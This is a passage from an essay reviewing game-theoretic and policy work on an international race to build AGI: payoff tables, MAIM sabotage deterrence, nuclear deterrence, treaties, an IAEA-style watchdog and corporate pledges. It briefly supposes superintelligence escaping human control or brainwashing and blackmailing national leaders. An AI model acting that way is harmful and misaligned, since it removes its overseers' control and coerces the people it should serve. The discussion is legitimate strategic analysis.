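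Write r for the chance that the winner loses control. A state that builds while its rival pauses expects (1 - r)W + rD, which is worse than 0 if r is above W/(W + |D|). Above that point the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. With W = 1, L = -1 and D = -9, one state's expected payoffs are:

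| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, rival pauses | 0.50 | -1.00 |
| It pauses, rival builds | -1.40 | -2.60 |
| Both build | -0.45 | -1.80 |

At 5%, a state does better by building, regardless of what its rival does. At 20%, it does better by matching its rival's choice to pause or build.

Papenhausen's and Tan's results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether the size of the catastrophe matters. If a state gives probability t to its rival pausing, then in Papenhausen's model it should pause when t × r × |D| is greater than (1 - r)W. The catastrophe drops out of this calculation when t is 0, as it does in Tan's model, and counts in full when t is 1, which gives Papenhausen's crossover.

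Between those extremes, a worse catastrophe reduces the trust that a pause requires. At a 20% chance of doom, a state should pause if it puts the chance that its rival will pause above 44%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold falls to 4%. So a shared catastrophe can deter, but only if a state has some trust that its rival will pause. Ash's fear of losing raises the trust required. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a 20% chance of doom rises from 44% to 62%, although the crossover stays at 10%.

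The cancellation also assumes that a second project adds no risk. Papenhausen acknowledged, in a comment on the post, that the result changes if the loser's AI could cause doom as well. If each project independently has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, the chance that at least one of two projects does is 36%. A state whose rival builds then expects -3.24 if it builds too and -2.60 if it pauses, so pausing is better. This may be the most promising route to deterrence without trust, but it fails if the first superintelligence can stop or control every later one, as Papenhausen's main model assumes.

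### When one side is behind

A shared catastrophe might deter only the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which has a head start. Each can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which removes the risk but slows it down. For some parameter values, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk ruin, while the other state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. If the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. If both fear it enough, either each pauses whatever the other does, or they face a stag hunt.

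Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is limited but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which ran that poll and campaigns for a moratorium, although they report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. But the model depends on what governments fear, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

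The evidence is mixed on whether the United States could expect China to hold back. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That plan makes a Chinese pause harder to count on, though it doesn't settle what China's government would do.

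### How much the winner takes

Tan sets S close to 0 because he predicts that an AGI would speed up its owner's progress in every field, including military technology, but he doesn't measure how quickly a follower could catch up. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about this prediction. Some fear that superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

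Catching up quickly would not be enough if the leader had already used its advantage. A rival that steals a copy of an AGI after three months has lost little if the leader only sold software in that time, but it has lost a great deal if the leader disabled the rival's weapons. Even if a follower could recover a quarter of the prize, Tan's threshold would rise only from 2 to 4.

The effect can be larger when a rival might hold back. In the RAND example with c = 1, the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 0.5 if the second mover's payoff rises from 2 to 8. That gain is less than c, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt even though the catastrophe is no worse. Abraham and colleagues add that the follower might even do better than the first mover by learning from its work, which would change the incentives in their model again.

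A decisive advantage for the winner does not prove that states should race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage, and argue that this prospect makes racing extremely dangerous because it raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

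### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing each other's progress can increase risk, although it would make trust between states easier. They assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck. The chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(-mg)), where g is a state's lead and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning if m is 1, and 99.3% if m is 50.

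Like *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they found that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. They also found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety, because each state's precautions then protect both states, and each has a reason to rely on the other's. States in this model can choose how careful to be but can't drop out, so it doesn't cover the case in which a second project adds risk and a state can avoid that risk by pausing.

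Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race but do harm near the end. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away, the leader can wait until its AGI is safe. If they report that the leader is about to finish, the follower may rush out an unsafe AGI because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Tan therefore wants to pair monitoring with a shared prize. Inspectors might also struggle to tell how close each side is, because tests of AI capabilities are often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

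## Deterrence by sabotage and international control, 2025 to 2026

In most of these models, a state whose rival is racing can only race too or hold back. In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described another option, which is to threaten to disable the rival's project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

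Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI might destroy everyone. Other states would therefore want to disrupt the project before it succeeded, through anything from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to dominate the others. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and thought the world was already close to it.

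Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival's project succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that MAIM needs neither a second strike nor a known culprit, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

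Sabotage alone has to be very reliable to deter a state. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage only makes the project fail, a state should still try unless the chance of failure is above 90%. If failure also brought a loss of 1,000 from retaliation, a chance of failure just over 8% would deter it.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the related objection in 2025 that a state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as it would from sabotage. (Karl Mueller, a strategy researcher at RAND, is not the Mueller who doubted that nuclear weapons kept the peace.) Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because the threats would force it to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage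 to buy time, but in making it they concede that the threat might not deter.

### Seeing the project and agreeing on a limit

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested as the main red line an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without human help and design their successors. Hendrycks expected this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and intervene.

David Abecassis disagreed in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a recursion might be too fast to stop, and that waiting for one leaves almost no room for error. It also might not have a clear beginning, because each new model speeds up human researchers a little more than the last. Setting an earlier threshold is hard too, since training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably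 predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from outside. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents, which supports Abecassis's point about gradual change.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months to years on most projections, and that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But both sides would recognise a national blackout, while two governments could disagree about whether a laboratory's AIs were assisting its researchers or had replaced them.

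Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to provide that information at first, since most AI companies have poor security. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is more doubtful that states can reliably observe each other's progress. If companies are left open to spies, some criminals could probably get in as well, which would help the rogue groups that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared.

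### Lasting damage and credible threats

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that developers can go back to a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with its training, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, but if it is typical, mutual sabotage might slow both states equally and leave the leader in front.

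Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. That could change if developers learn to spread training across many smaller sites, a possibility Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

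A state that could disable its rival's AGI project might still hold back for fear of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open the option of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. So nuclear deterrence, which Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought too weak for a world with AGI, might be strong enough to protect a state while it builds AGI.

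Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to act as they come to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They want states to start with mild interference and escalate in steps, so that a rival has time to believe the threat and back down. This would also give a determined rival time to protect its data centres.

MIRI concludes that states should draw their red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and stop anyone from developing advanced AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, instead proposes replacing threats with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, want the United States to make its AI industry harder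 to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

This is closer to Wohlstetter's thinking than MAIM is, because an industry that can survive an attack gives a rival less reason to launch one. But sabotage can't deter a project that can survive it, so a state has to choose between the two strategies.

### Fearon's case for the nuclear deterrent

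MAIM assumes that a state without superintelligence could be helpless against a state that has it. James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND. He argues that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence in only two ways, by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely even with superintelligence.

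A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a very intelligent AI couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys, random movements and control systems disconnected from outside networks. An attack on the defender's communications would probably work only for a while. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without missiles. A state could take many of these countermeasures without its own AGI.

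If Fearon is right, an AGI wouldn't let its owner conquer a nuclear power, even if it made the owner enormously rich. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

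This counts against the 2018 paper's picture of a state with an AGI getting its way in every dispute. It counts less against the paper's examples of economic attacks and false information, since Fearon's argument about coercion covers "truly vital interests". Fearon worries most that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and help propagandists destroy public trust. MAD offers little protection against either danger, and they overlap with the ones Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy described.

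Fearon also accepts that AGI might weaken a particular country's deterrent until the country adapts, and that the rush to adapt could be dangerous. Fearon leaves one case unanswered, an AGI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among their five biggest problems.

Rendall and colleagues replied in October 2026 that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also objected to Fearon's remark that nobody can usefully define something beyond human conception, arguing that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

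The second objection does little to weaken Fearon's argument. Fearon expressly took no position on AIs that threaten people on their own initiative, the danger Rendall and colleagues had in mind. The limits Fearon describes come from physics, randomness and missing information, which might constrain a superintelligence too. The gorilla comparison is harder to dismiss, but it would apply equally to any prediction about superintelligence, including that a superintelligence will give its owner world domination.

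### Would a state start a war to stop an AGI?

Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a false belief about AGI could cause a war even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do. Rendall and colleagues agree that an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that they would start one over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Taiwan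 adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

The first of these reasons for doubt isn't very reassuring, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to attack over it but also little reason to prevent their own companies from losing control of one. If they changed their minds late in a race, they would have to decide quickly and with little preparation. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also considers that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself, not only to deny them to a rival.

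Mueller groups the ways to avert such an attack into protecting AI projects, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. Of the three, threatening to retaliate is the least useful against sabotage that is hard to trace. Sharing technology would need an agreement, which leads back to the kind of international control that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted.

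### A treaty and a single project

As of December 2026, no equivalent of the Benevolent AGI Treaty proposed in 2018 exists. The nearest thing is a much more modest request from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. On 23 November he asked countries to produce a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

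Private proposals go further. Rendall and colleagues list calls for international limits on superintelligence and for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. They also list two plans from 2026, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* by the philosopher William MacAskill and *AI 2040: Plan A* by Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring to verify a ban. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, so even a successful ban might not last.

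An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, objects that arms control works by counting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology whose inputs countries compete over. It adds that China, which is behind in advanced models and hardware, would gain by slowing everyone else down. The objection about counting is strong against a treaty that tries to count AI systems but weaker against one that counts chips, which are an input. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that inspectors could account for most of a country's advanced computing power, because each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second. Such inspections could cover the largest AI projects but not the many small ones.

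In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We must pace the frontier*. President Trump played down calls for a slowdown that month. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

A single worldwide AGI project is a more distant prospect than a treaty. Brundage and others have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. But in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues think a joint monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy after 1945.

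They have more hope for joint research on safety, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But in Papenhausen's example, reducing the chance of doom from 20% to 5% turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing safety research could therefore lead states that would have paused out of fear to race instead, although each attempt would be less dangerous.

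### A watchdog on the model of the IAEA

No watchdog has the power to shut down AGI programmes. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence in 2023, and the oversight that Guterres requested might develop into one. It is harder to explain why a state that is behind in the race would agree to stop.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, base their proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and in return get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the AI version, the leader would share some of its discoveries and the laggard would stay out of the most dangerous research. The laggard would get useful technology that the leader had already tested, and the leader would have less reason to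 rush.

Stafford and Trager tested this bargain in a model in which two states build up knowledge over time, never know when the next breakthrough will come, and can both suffer if either one's new technology goes wrong. Sharing technology can work in cases where paying the laggard can't. If the leader makes regular payments, it eventually gets so far ahead that the laggard couldn't catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it.

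Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between the two states. If ordinary advances in AI bring small enough benefits, the leader can keep a laggard out as long as the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and the prize for winning is high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Sometimes the gap can't be too small either, presumably because a nearly level state would rather try to win. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025, but Stafford and Trager don't convert their gap into months, so it is unclear whether six months is within the workable range.

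The bargain can work even if monitoring is imperfect. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, so it loses revenue by cheating. That loss might not matter much to a leader that expects to reach superintelligence soon.

Stafford and Trager point out that around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, which they attribute partly to alliances. The precedent is limited for AGI because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The AI version would likewise let the leader continue towards AGI, with less pressure but no obligation to stop, whereas the 2018 watchdog was supposed to restrain the leader too.

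Brundage suggests enforcing common safety rules on everyone by making access to new chips conditional on compliance, followed by trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military threats from a coalition. Brundage distinguishes these threats from a pre-emptive strike because they would respond to violations of clearly defined standards. Such standards would give states the agreed red lines that MAIM lacks, but military threats against China or the United States would still risk nuclear war. Withholding chips is safer but works only against countries that can't make good enough chips themselves.

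### Companies

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is the nearest thing to the 2018 paper's consortium of companies. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, alongside six countries, including France and Canada. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

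The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A company that does sign therefore still has to compete with two of the largest American developers, and the two states most likely to race have made no commitment.

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a stricter arrangement, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of their markets. The cartel could make AI weapons easier to monitor without opening every civilian laboratory to foreign inspectors. It would help less with AGI, because the same system could design both medicines and weapons.
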